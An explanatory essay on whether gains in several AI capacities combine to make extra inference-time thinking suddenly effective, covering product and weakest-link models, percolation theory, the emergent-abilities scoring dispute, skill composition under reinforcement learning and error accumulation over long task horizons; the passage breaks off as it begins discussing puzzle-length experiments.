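# Threshold effects when AI capabilities combine: does extra thinking suddenly start to pay?

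## The hypothesis and how a threshold could be recognised

AI systems often do better on a hard problem when they work on it for longer, but how much better depends on what else they can do. One hypothesis about AI progress is that modest gains in several separate capacities (reasoning, memory, finding documents, telling good sources from bad, noticing mistakes) could combine to make extra thinking sharply more effective.

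A human researcher who reasons well but forgets each day's results overnight would spend most of an extra week working them out again. One who remembers everything but cannot tell a careful study from a careless one would also gain little, because the extra material collected would contain the same share of bad work. A researcher with tolerable memory and judgement might gain a great deal from the week, even without reasoning any better than the first. Whether the value of the extra week would jump at some point as memory and judgement improved, or rise gradually, is a separate and harder question.

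### Models, agents and extra thinking

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one. Training fixes the network's internal settings. Inference-time compute is the computation the trained model then does on a particular task, usually counted in tokens. A model uses more of it when it writes a longer chain of reasoning before answering, tries the problem several times, or goes back over a draft. A token budget is the maximum number of tokens the system may read and write on one task.

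The model can work only from its context window, the text that fits into its input at one time. An agent is a language model running in a loop with other software. The model picks an action, such as searching the web or saving a note. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the context window, and the model then picks the next action. The loop usually includes a checker, which judges whether an answer or a step is right. The checker can be a program, another model, or the same model reading the work a second time.

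### Herd's argument from human cognition

The clearest early statement of the hypothesis came in 2023 from Seth Herd, who had spent about twenty years studying how the brain directs its own thinking. Programmers had just begun to run GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, inside scripts such as AutoGPT, which let it set subgoals, search the web and store notes. Herd called these combinations "language model cognitive architectures", after the computer models of the mind that psychologists build from interacting parts.

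In Herd's account, the two most important parts were executive function and episodic memory. Executive function is psychologists' term for the abilities people use to manage their own thinking, such as keeping to a goal, breaking it into steps, and noticing that an approach has failed. Episodic memory is memory for particular past events. Herd argued that these two and web search improve one another, and he gave mechanisms for this.

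GPT-4 seemed to make better use of a short, relevant text than of a full context window. A memory store lets the system move old text out of the context, where it would interfere with reasoning, and bring back only the passages relevant to the current step. But the store returns whatever resembles the cue, so the system needs executive function to choose the cue. Herd's example was an agent ordering a hairbrush online. If the order fails, memories of purchases on similar websites are helpful. If the agent can't find a hairbrush, it is more helpful to remember times when hairbrushes were called something else. One extra call to the model, asking which part of the task is difficult, is enough to pick the right cue. Executive function also includes noticing failure. AutoGPT often got stuck in loops, and Herd suggested that the script could ask the model whether its recent history looked repetitive.

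Together, the capabilities produce iterated, goal-directed thinking, which Herd considers the most important property of the arrangement. The system reaches a provisional conclusion, tests it against memory and new information, and changes the plan. A year later, in *Real AGI*, Herd added a similar loop between reasoning and learning to the list. A system can store the results of slow, effortful reasoning and use the stored strategies to reason with less effort next time.

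Herd hedged all this heavily. He called the 2023 case speculative and optimistic, and accepted that enough might go wrong for larger models alone to overtake the approach. Repeated calls to a big model are slow and expensive. AutoGPT had done little that was useful, and he did not know how well its memory worked. Readers of *Real AGI* added that the connections between the parts would have to be learned, which could become the bottleneck. Herd acknowledged that his own two attempts to join up cognitive components, before language models, had been a nightmare, but he expected a language model to be a much better controller than anything available then.

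The 2023 essay argued from human cognition and offered no measurements. People with damage to the frontal cortex or the memory system do badly at complex tasks. This is decent evidence that human thinking needs those parts, but much weaker evidence about how much a language model gains from a crude software substitute for each. It also doesn't show whether the gain would be sudden. Herd later predicted a discontinuity, though a blunted one, because an agent would probably work only partly for a while before it worked well.

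### Three ways for capacities to combine

"Improve one another" can mean several things. Suppose a task calls on five capacities, each scored between 0 and 1. The simplest rule averages the scores, so strength in one capacity makes up for weakness in another. A product rule multiplies them, which is correct if each score is the chance that a capacity does its part, the chances are independent, and any single failure makes the whole task fail. Under a weakest-link rule, the result equals the lowest score, and the capacity with that score is the bottleneck.

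| Scores of the five capacities | Sum (as an average) | Product | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| One at 0.9, four at 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| All at 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| All at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Four at 0.9, one at 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

If all five capacities start at 0.7 and one rises to 0.9, the sum gains 0.04, the product gains about 0.05, and the weakest link gains nothing. If all five rise to 0.9, the sum gains 0.20, five times as much as before. The product gains 0.42, although the five separate gains add up to only 0.24. The weakest link gains 0.20, although each change alone would add nothing. Synergy is a joint gain larger than the separate gains added together, and Herd's argument depends on capacities combining by something like the product or weakest-link rule.

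The last row shows the case of the missing piece. Raising the one bad score from 0.2 to 0.9 takes the product from 0.13 to 0.59. The product rises in a straight line as that score improves, so if the result shot up, it is because somebody fixed the bad capacity quickly. Someone who watched only the final result might well call this a breakthrough. Under the weakest-link rule, the result also rises in a straight line until the lowest score catches up with the others. It then stops rising, because further progress depends on the other scores.

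Success on real tasks is rarely the sum of an agent's separate capabilities. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in language-model agents, reports that agents which get most individual tool calls right, or meet most of the separate constraints on a plan, frequently fail the task as a whole. This would happen if success rates multiply. An agent that meets each of ten independent constraints 90% of the time meets all ten about 35% of the time. It would also happen if the weakest capability limits the whole, and the review's general pattern fits both explanations. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because a hard problem tends to be hard for every capability at once. Nor does simple multiplication apply when an agent notices a failure and repairs it.

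Economists know the weakest-link rule from the study of production. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer now gives its user 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody has become 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix at once, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones concludes that large gains cannot come until automation has removed the vast majority of the weak links. On that view, improvements can accumulate for years with modest effect, and much of the benefit comes late.

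Current systems are uneven enough to have bottlenecks. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight groups of abilities for a range of AI systems and finds a similar profile across them, with factual memory and language among the strongest and action planning and instrumental reasoning among the weakest. The estimates assume a softened weakest-link rule, in which the lowest ability counts most but the others still count a little, so they are only weak evidence for that rule.

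### Steep curves and true thresholds

The hypothesis needs a threshold, meaning a level of capacity below which extra thinking does little or even harms, and above which it works. None of these rules contains one. If *n* capacities all stand at a level *x* and rise together, their product is *x* to the power *n*, which can rise very steeply. With twenty capacities, a rise from 0.9 to 0.99 lifts the product from 0.12 to 0.82. But the curve is smooth, and no level of *x* marks a change in kind.

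Discontinuous progress and fast continuous progress are easy to confuse, partly because the choice of axis can make the same progress look like either. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a 2020 essay, gives the example of world output over the last 10,000 years. The figures fit a single accelerating curve, so one can call the growth continuous, but on a scale of millennia the industrial revolution seems to come out of nowhere. The essay therefore reserves "discontinuous" for a switch to a new mode of growth, however fast the old mode was.

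Inference-time compute raises the same problem. Suppose each doubling of the token budget adds five points to a test score, a pattern called log-linear returns. On an axis where every doubling takes up the same width, the results form a straight line, showing a steady gain from extra thinking. On an axis marked in plain tokens, the same results form a curve that almost flattens, because gaining five points takes a hundred times as many extra tokens between 100 million and 200 million as between one million and two million. All-or-nothing scoring can also mislead, because it may make gradual improvement in the parts of a task look like a jump in the whole. Synergy depends on the scale too. On a logarithmic scale, the product rule becomes a sum, so each improvement adds a fixed amount whatever the others do, and the surplus in the table disappears.

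The choice of index can greatly change how large an improvement appears. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) took published scores for GPT-4 and its 2025 successor GPT-5 in ten cognitive domains and combined them by different rules. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the ordinary average rises from 27 to 58, the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product) rises from 0 to 16, and the stricter harmonic mean stays at 0. The 16 is a little artificial, because GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and the geometric mean would also be zero if Fourati had not replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. He then imagined a successor that differed only in raising that one score from 0 to 30. The average would rise by three points, but his stricter measures would rise substantially. A chart of the geometric mean would therefore show a jump when memory improved, whether or not the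 system could do anything new.

The usual model for a real change in kind is a nuclear chain reaction. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines a threshold effect by the number of new neutrons that each neutron in a lump of uranium leads to. The reaction peters out if that number is just below one and runs away if it is just above one, though the underlying physics is the same. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that human intelligence may have needed many factors to each be "good enough" before it came together, and that fixing AI's long-term memory might have a similar effect. They also say that nobody knows where such thresholds lie.

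Turing (1950) made this comparison before AI was a field. He wrote that most human minds, given an idea, produce on average less than one idea in reply, while a small proportion respond with a whole theory of secondary and more remote ideas. He called the first kind "subcritical" and asked whether a machine could be made supercritical, like the second. He did not think he had proved anything, and described the passage as a recitation "tending to produce belief".

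Suppose each idea leads to an average of *k* useful new ideas. Starting from one idea, the total after *n* rounds is 1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ⁻¹. If *k* is below one, the total never exceeds 1/(1 − *k*), however long the thinking goes on. That limit is two ideas at *k* = 0.5 and ten at *k* = 0.9. If *k* is one or more, the total grows without limit as the thinking continues.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed over how much we can learn about AI from such sums. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had argued that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky answered that there is a huge gap in behaviour between multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001. The size of the gap depends on how long the process runs. After 100 rounds the two factors give totals of about 95 and 105, a difference few would notice. After 10,000 rounds they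 give about 1,000 and 22 million. An experimenter who can afford only a few rounds could therefore miss a real threshold.

The steep product and the feedback loop can also work together, which is perhaps the most favourable version of the hypothesis. Suppose every idea suggests three follow-ups (an arbitrary number), and a follow-up becomes a useful new idea only if all five capacities succeed. With each capacity at 0.7, *k* is 3 × 0.17, or about 0.5, and unlimited thinking yields about two ideas in total. A modest improvement in each capacity, to 0.8, raises *k* to 0.98 and the total to about 59. A second step of the same size, to 0.9, raises *k* to 1.77 and removes the limit on the total. Real problems may not contain such a loop, and where they do, good ideas run out and duplicates pile up, so *k* probably falls as the work proceeds.

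Errors can also produce a threshold. A system that introduces more errors than it fixes when reviewing its own work will get worse with extra thinking, and one that fixes more than it introduces will get better.

Rescaling a score can change how steep its curve looks, but it can't turn a falling curve into a rising one as long as better answers still score above worse ones. A smooth rescaling also can't make a curve that has levelled off start rising. The useful experiment therefore varies the token budget over a wide range, at several levels of capacity, and checks whether the effect of extra thinking changes direction or stops levelling off as capacity changes. A single jump in score from one model to the next is weak evidence of a threshold, since a steep but smooth curve can produce one too.

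Sharp crossings may also be uncommon even where the parts depend on one another. Christiano argued that developers try to make every system as useful as they can. If an ability is very valuable, they will accept a slower or less economical system to get a weak form of it early, and its effects will then grow gradually. Yudkowsky replied that some continuous step can always be found in the history of an invention, and that chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but less than a tenth of the human impact. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* says that whether progress is gradual depends on the technology. Guns improved gradually because a gun without some of the later inventions still worked, though less well, whereas a fission bomb without one of its essential parts does not work at all. An AI system with a poor memory and a poor sense of which sources to trust can clearly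 still do something, so it seems more like the gun, but this may not hold on long tasks.

Evidence can come from small trained networks, frontier agents or research mathematics, and a threshold found in one of these settings may depend heavily on conditions specific to that setting, such as a checker that never makes a mistake. Three questions therefore apply to each case: how the capacities combine, whether there is a true threshold or only a steep smooth curve, and how far the result holds beyond the tasks, models and budgets that produced it.

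## Combined skills in small trained models

Small networks are a good place to look for a threshold because the experimenter chooses the parts of a task and can measure each part separately from the whole. But the results bear on only part of the hypothesis, because most of the experiments track a combined skill as a network gets more training, while the hypothesis is about the effect of extra thinking after training.

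### Why multiplied skills arrive late

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained small diffusion models to draw coloured shapes. Diffusion models make an image by removing noise from it step by step. Each shape was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, giving eight combinations. The training images covered four of them, the large red circle and the three shapes that differ from it in one property. A small blue triangle differs from each of these four in at least two properties, so a model could draw one only by combining what it had learned about size, colour and shape. To score the drawings, the researchers trained a classifier for each property and multiplied the probabilities that the size, colour and shape were right.

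By the fourth pass through the training data, the network got sizes and shapes roughly right, but it drew most things in red until about the tenth. Around the twentieth pass it could use blue in combinations close to those in the training images, and around the fortieth it suddenly began to draw small blue triangles. An additive score, which gave credit for each property separately, rose much more smoothly. Okawa and colleagues concluded that a combined ability depends on the product of the abilities that make it up, and suggested that this partly explains sudden gains in much larger networks.

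Multiplying the scores only partly explains the jump. The network already had shape and size roughly right, so the product jumped mainly because the colour score did. An average of the three scores would show the same jump at about a third of the height. The jump seems mostly to reflect the network learning colour late. A repeat with photographs of faces, using gender, smiling and hair colour as the properties, only partly reproduced the order of learning. The researchers compared their networks to laboratory mice, which are useful for forming hypotheses about people but not for treating them.

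A simple formula from the same work isolates the effect of multiplication. Suppose a skill has *n* parts, the network has a chance *p* of learning each part at every training step, and it never forgets a part. After *t* steps it has learned any given part with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ, and all of them with probability (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ)ⁿ. To find when this reaches some level *P*, take the *n*th root of *P* and call it *r*. The answer is log(1 − *r*) / log(1 − *p*), rounded up to a whole step. With a 1% chance per step, the formula gives these times:

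| Parts in the skill | Step at which it reaches 10% | 50% | 90% | Steps from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 69 | 230 | 219 |
| 5 | 100 | 204 | 386 | 286 |
| 50 | 309 | 427 | 614 | 305 |

A skill with more parts arrives later. The five-part skill also takes slightly more training steps than the one-part skill to rise from 10% to 90%, but its rise looks steeper on a logarithmic axis. The one-part skill needs about 21 times as much training to reach 90% as to reach 10%, the five-part skill needs less than four times as much, and the fifty-part skill needs only twice as much. Researchers often plot scale on logarithmic axes, so a skill with many parts will tend to look as if it appears suddenly.

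The delay grows only with the logarithm of the number of parts, so large combinations follow small ones fairly soon. Ten parts make 1,023 possible combinations, and eleven make 2,047. Okawa and colleagues therefore expected an explosion of capabilities in a network that trains for long enough. Their formula assumes a network can combine any parts it has, but later experiments have put that assumption in doubt.

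### Doubling the combination with each tenfold increase in scale

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) applies similar reasoning to large language models and arrives at a much slower process. It doesn't require a list of skills. It assumes that understanding any piece of text takes a few skills drawn at random, and that a model that misunderstands the text will get multiple-choice questions about it wrong. For example, working out who "they" are in "The councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence" takes some grammar, a grasp of cause and effect, and some knowledge of councils and demonstrations.

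The other ingredient is a scaling law, a measured relation between the size of a model, the amount of its training data and its error in predicting the next word. Some of this error is unavoidable, because a text can often continue in more than one way. The rest, called the excess, roughly halves when the model and the data both grow tenfold.

Suppose a model misunderstands 10% of texts. It will then misunderstand some part of up to 20% of random pairs of texts. Suppose also that a model ten times larger, trained on ten times more data, misunderstands only 5% of single texts, and so at most 10% of pairs. A pair of texts requires twice as many skills as a single text. The argument that guarantees the smaller model a certain competence on single skills therefore guarantees the larger model the same competence on pairs of skills. Another tenfold increase extends this to sets of four skills,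 and a third to sets of eight.

These are lower limits, so the real gains could be larger. Even these limits imply that a model can combine skills in ways that its training text did not include. With 10,000 skills, there are more than 400 trillion possible sets of four, far too many for the text to include them all.

Training compute grows with the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data, so each doubling of the number of skills a model can combine takes about a hundred times as much compute. In this theory, the improvement is gradual and no scale is special, and Arora and Goyal thought "slow emergence" was the more accurate term.

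### How a network of skills becomes connected

A real threshold can arise if the value of each new skill or fact depends on what it connects to. Percolation theory, a branch of mathematics that physicists use to study phase transitions, describes how this happens.

Suppose a network is trained on text that mentions a tall man, a tall lawyer and a stoic lawyer. We can draw a dot for each entity (man, lawyer) and each property (tall, stoic), and a line for each pairing in the text. A path runs from "man" through "tall" and "lawyer" to "stoic", so the network could infer that a man can be stoic even if the text never mentions it. While there are few lines, the dots form small clusters. A new line usually adds one dot to a cluster or joins two small clusters, so each new fact supports few inferences. As the clusters grow, a new line is more likely to join two large ones, which makes the next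 merger larger still. At a critical density of lines, a single giant cluster starts to form, and every entity in it has a path to every property in it.

The simplest version has one kind of dot, say skills, with an average of *c* links each. Following the links from one skill leads to *c* others on average, and each of those leads to *c* more. As with Turing's ideas, the links soon run out if *c* is below one, and may continue through much of the network if *c* is above one. A skill lies outside the giant cluster only if none of its links leads there, so the share *g* of skills inside the cluster satisfies *g* = 1 − e^(−*cg*). For any *c* up to one, the only solution is zero. The share is 18% at 1.1 links per skill, 58% at 1.5, and 80% at 2.

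This is a true threshold, unlike the product rule, under which every improvement raises the result at least a little. In a very large network, the giant cluster's share stays at exactly zero until the average reaches one link per skill. It then grows continuously, which physicists call a second-order transition. In a small network, the change is more gradual.

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, looked for this transition in a small language model. They invented a language with its own grammar, 900 entities and 18,000 properties in ten classes, and rules about which properties an entity can have. The model learned the grammar in about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, just as its grammar reached its best level, its performance at matching subjects and objects with verbs rose from almost zero to perfect. Soon after, it suddenly improved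 at two other tasks, putting scrambled sentences in order and writing sentences around given words. The model seems to have needed the grammar before it could do the matching, and several tasks then benefited together.

The model took much longer to learn to match entities with descriptive properties. The researchers calculated that a model that only memorised the pairs it had seen could get at most about 20% of these matches right. After a long plateau, the model improved again, to 30% to 35%, so it must have been inferring pairs it had never seen.

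Percolation theory predicts when this should happen. With two kinds of dot, the giant cluster appears once the number of lines reaches about the square root of the number of possible pairs. For 100 entities and 10,000 properties, that is 1,000 of the million possible pairs, or 0.1%. Quadrupling the number of properties should therefore make the change take twice as long to appear. When Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties, the delay did grow with the square root of that number. The delay in learning to unscramble descriptive sentences grew much faster, in proportion to the number of properties to the power 1.5, and they could not explain why.

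The match in timing is good evidence for a threshold in this toy language. But past the threshold, accuracy rose slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the training data, so each further gain took several times as much training as the last.

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) theoretically extends the idea to large language models. In this theory, a model can link two skills if they have appeared together often enough in its training and it already has the simpler skills that both require. It can do a task that needs several skills if all of them belong to the giant cluster of linked skills, so the product rule applies in addition to the threshold. The chance that it can do a five-skill task is 0.02% at 1.1 links per skill, 32% at two links and 74% at three.

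If all the skills in a task are equally advanced, the calculated accuracy rises in a step. If they range over many levels of difficulty, the steps come at different scales and add up to a smooth curve. If they fall into separate groups of levels, the curve has plateaus with a rise after each. The theory is hard to refute because almost any curve would fit it. It also makes the strong assumption that a model that can combine A with B and B with C can combine A with C. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still presents percolation as one of several solvable models of sudden gains, none of which covers every case.

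### The dispute over scoring

Much of this theory was developed to explain "emergent abilities", tasks on which small language models score almost nothing and larger ones suddenly do well. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the suddenness usually comes from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model's chance of getting each digit right rises steadily with size from 50% to 95%. The expected number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 0.25, but the share of completely correct answers rises from 3% to 77%, with most of the rise at the end. A small test makes the improvement look even more sudden, because a model that is right once in a thousand questions will usually score zero out of a hundred.

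"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. It used several sizes of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, on multiplication and addition problems with long answers. The share of exact answers seemed to jump suddenly as the models got larger, but the number of wrong digits in the same outputs fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. The paper also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

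One reply is that some tasks need every part to be right. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, so for a user who needs the whole answer, the steep curve describes how useful the model is. Partial credit can also hide how close an answer is. Lubana and colleagues point out that if the correct answer is 21, counting wrong digits gives 22 and 11 the same score, although 22 is much closer. Schaeffer's argument still undermines the idea that nobody could have predicted the rise, because anyone who measured the digits could have done so.

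Another reply is that some jumps remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports results from two large multiple-choice exams at many stages of training. The probability given to the correct answer and another continuous measure began to improve at the same point as accuracy, when the model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level. The choice of score can't easily explain this, although a flat stretch in the results may contain gains too small to measure.

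Later work has mostly accepted both points. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that continuous scores smooth out some of the jumps. In other cases, training runs that differ only in their random seed fall into two distinct groups, which looks more like a real qualitative change. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) follows Schaeffer's advice to take continuous measurements inside the network and still finds abrupt changes. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, accordingly distinguish a threshold in the scoring from a change in the computation a model has learned. They say continuous scores and probes of the network's internals should be used to tell the two apart.

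### Whether models can use the skills they have

All of these theories assume that a network can use its skills together once it has them, or once enough links join them. Since 2025, several groups have tested this assumption more directly, mostly with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training makes higher-scoring attempts more likely.

Models that had learned individual skills often could not combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, reinforcement learning on separate skills often raised models' scores above 69% on each skill, but in almost all cases the same models failed when a problem required two of the skills together.

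He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same pattern with data structures, the lists and trees in which programs store information. They trained some copies of a model on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and others on sequences in which each operation starts from the previous result. Both groups had the same number of training steps. The copies trained on single operations improved little on sequences, while those trained on sequences improved on both kinds of task.

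The contrast was greatest on tasks that split into branches whose results the model later has to merge. Every copy was almost perfect at the single operations in these tasks, but copies that had practised only single operations quickly fell to nearly zero accuracy on the whole tasks as the problems got longer. Independent errors on single steps would not cause such a large drop, since a model with 99% accuracy per step would still complete thirty steps correctly 74% of the time.

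This is partly because a long task puts the model in situations that practice on single steps never included. The model also has to do things that aren't part of any single step, such as switching between operations or going back for the result of an earlier branch. Joining skills is therefore a separate skill, and here it was the bottleneck. Practice on whole tasks helped a lot, but the copies trained this way also got sharply worse as the branching tasks grew. The models were small, with four to eight billion parameters. A pilot study on calling software tools gave preliminary signs of the same asymmetry.

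Once a model has practised some combinations, it can often handle others. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of functions that transform text strings, then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations of two. The model learned to apply pairs it had never practised and chains of more than two. The ability also carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic skills. Training the model to predict the same data token by token had none of these effects.

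*Composition-RL* (2026) used similar training on problems that join two existing ones. On problems that join three, this training raised accuracy from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.

The simple formula for learning *n* parts ignores how the parts fit together, which also matters. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models learned expressions that split evenly, like (*a* + *b*) × (*c* − *d*), before deeply nested ones, like *a* − (*b* ÷ (*c* + *d*)), and remained unreliable on expressions with most of the nesting on the right.

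Researchers disagree about whether a model can start combining skills without being shown how. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models solved chains of algebra problems. Reinforcement learning greatly improved their performance on chains of three to five if their earlier training included worked examples with two parts. Without such examples, it brought no improvement, although the models had every skill they needed. The study describes this as in tension with Yuan's result.

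One possible reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning needs successes to build on. A model that solves a combined problem once in a hundred attempts will soon produce some, but one that succeeds once in a million may never do so during training. If so, learning to combine skills would have a practical threshold that depends on how many attempts the training allows.

Some sceptics doubt that reinforcement learning teaches new skills, and think it mainly makes a model more likely to produce answers it could already reach. As evidence, a blog post by Yuan and colleagues cites the finding that the trained model's advantage over the original model shrinks when both get many attempts at each problem. If the sceptics are right, a model that has the component skills may need only more inference-time compute to combine them.

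*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (2026) tested this with a small network that rewrites strings of symbols by fixed rules. The researchers knew exactly what the network had seen in its original training. After reinforcement learning, it solved new problems that it had rarely solved before, even with far more attempts. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) likewise attributes the gains on unfamiliar problems to recombining steps the model already knows.

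The experiment with rewriting rules comes closest to testing the hypothesis about extra thinking. The original network had the basic skills but could not combine them, and giving it many more attempts helped little. Comparing the network before and after training cannot show whether extra attempts start to help at a particular level of the ability to combine skills or become more useful gradually as that ability improves.

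## Long chains of simple steps

A model that can combine its skills may still fail at a long task, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. The simplest case is a task that repeats one easy step. We can then calculate how much a small gain in accuracy on that step raises the chance of completing the whole task correctly.

### From step accuracy to horizon length

Suppose a system gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the task. This is the product rule with all the scores equal, so the chance of completing *H* steps is *p*ᴴ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked how long a task can get before the success rate drops to some level *s*. Setting *p*ᴴ = *s* and taking logarithms gives *H* ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), so

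*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

They call *H* the horizon length and usually set *s* at 50%.

| Step accuracy | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 99% |

When accuracy is high, ln(*p*) is almost exactly minus the error rate. Since ln(0.5) is about −0.69, the horizon at 50% success is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Cutting errors tenfold therefore makes this horizon about ten times longer, whether the cut is from 10% to 1% or from 0.1% to 0.01%.

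On a test of single steps, a rise from 99.9% to 99.99% would look like no progress, which is the illusion in the paper's title. To reach horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps, a system needs step accuracies of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. The gains in accuracy keep shrinking while the horizon grows exponentially. The research organisation METR has found similar exponential growth in the length of software tasks that AI can do.

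The formula for the horizon has no threshold, although Sinha and colleagues write that the horizon takes off beyond a "threshold" of step accuracy and point to sharp growth above 80%. The horizon is three steps at 80% and seven at 90%, and where the curve seems to turn upwards depends mostly on the range of the vertical axis. The curve is almost a straight line when the horizon is plotted against the error rate with logarithmic scales on both axes. The steep growth still matters in practice, because a 100-step job almost always fails at 90% step accuracy and usually succeeds at 99.9%.

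### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues tested real models by giving each one a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn the model received one word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with only the new total. The model got all the knowledge it needed from the dictionary and its plan from the words, so it could fail only in carrying out that plan.

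The experiment covered two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the smallest got the first word right almost every time. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% success within 15 turns when run without thinking, which by the formula implies an average step accuracy of about 95% at most. Larger models lasted for many more turns than smaller ones, although they had hardly any advantage on the first turn.

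The models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. They did a little worse when they had to keep a running total, and worse still when they also had to look up the numbers. As with the data-structure tasks that He and colleagues used, combining the operations was harder than doing any one of them alone.

### Errors that lead to more errors

In the experiment, accuracy on single turns fell as the run went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, so early mistakes carried into later totals don't alone explain the drop.

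One possible cause was the growing length of the text. Another was that the model was imitating its own mistakes, since a list of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of past errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length caused some of the drop. Accuracy fell further as they increased the share of errors in a history of the same length, an effect they call self-conditioning.

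Making the models larger removed only the effect of length. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they still got worse as the share of errors rose. Thinking removed the effect of earlier errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were about as accurate at turn 100 when every answer in the history was wrong as when every answer was correct.

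This may be because reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the task right, not for continuing the text. It may also be because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. Prompting Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals had mixed results, because the checks filled up the context window and sometimes contained new arithmetic errors.

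Self-conditioning is a feedback loop in which mistakes lead to more mistakes, so it could have a real threshold, like the one for Turing's ideas, at the point where each mistake causes one more on average. Sinha and colleagues did not measure this average, so it is unclear whether thinking takes a model across such a threshold or just lowers its error rate.

The effect probably extends beyond sums. They also reviewed records of failed agent runs in three more realistic settings, and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They admit that deciding which steps in such a run were wrong is partly subjective.

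### How far thinking extends the chain

In another test, the models received many words at once and had to give the total in a single reply. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3, a model with 670 billion parameters, failed at four words. Its thinking version, R1, handled over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the steps were independent, GPT-5 would be making about one error in 10,000 steps and would succeed half the time on lists of about 6,800 words.

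Going from fewer than four steps to more than 100 is a very large gain from extra thinking. But the test did not vary the token budget at several levels of step accuracy, so it can't show whether thinking starts to help at a particular level of accuracy. The kind of thinking also seems to matter. When Gemma3 used the same number of tokens to produce many short answers and took the most common one, it improved only a little.

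These models are all from 2025, and newer ones would probably get much further, but the measurements from 2026 use different tasks. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that turns any text into a 32-character code. This took 196 tool calls in a row, and the model had to carry four large numbers from each call to the next without a mistake.

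On the better of two hosting services, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of those codes (62%) were correct. A step accuracy of 99% would give 14%. Another 71 runs there produced no code, though some of these were test runs that the researchers had stopped. Success fell sharply when the software deleted the model's earlier reasoning, although the same kind of deletion may have protected Qwen3 from its old mistakes.

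### The dispute over longer puzzles

The best-known evidence of a sudden limit comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested models on four puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

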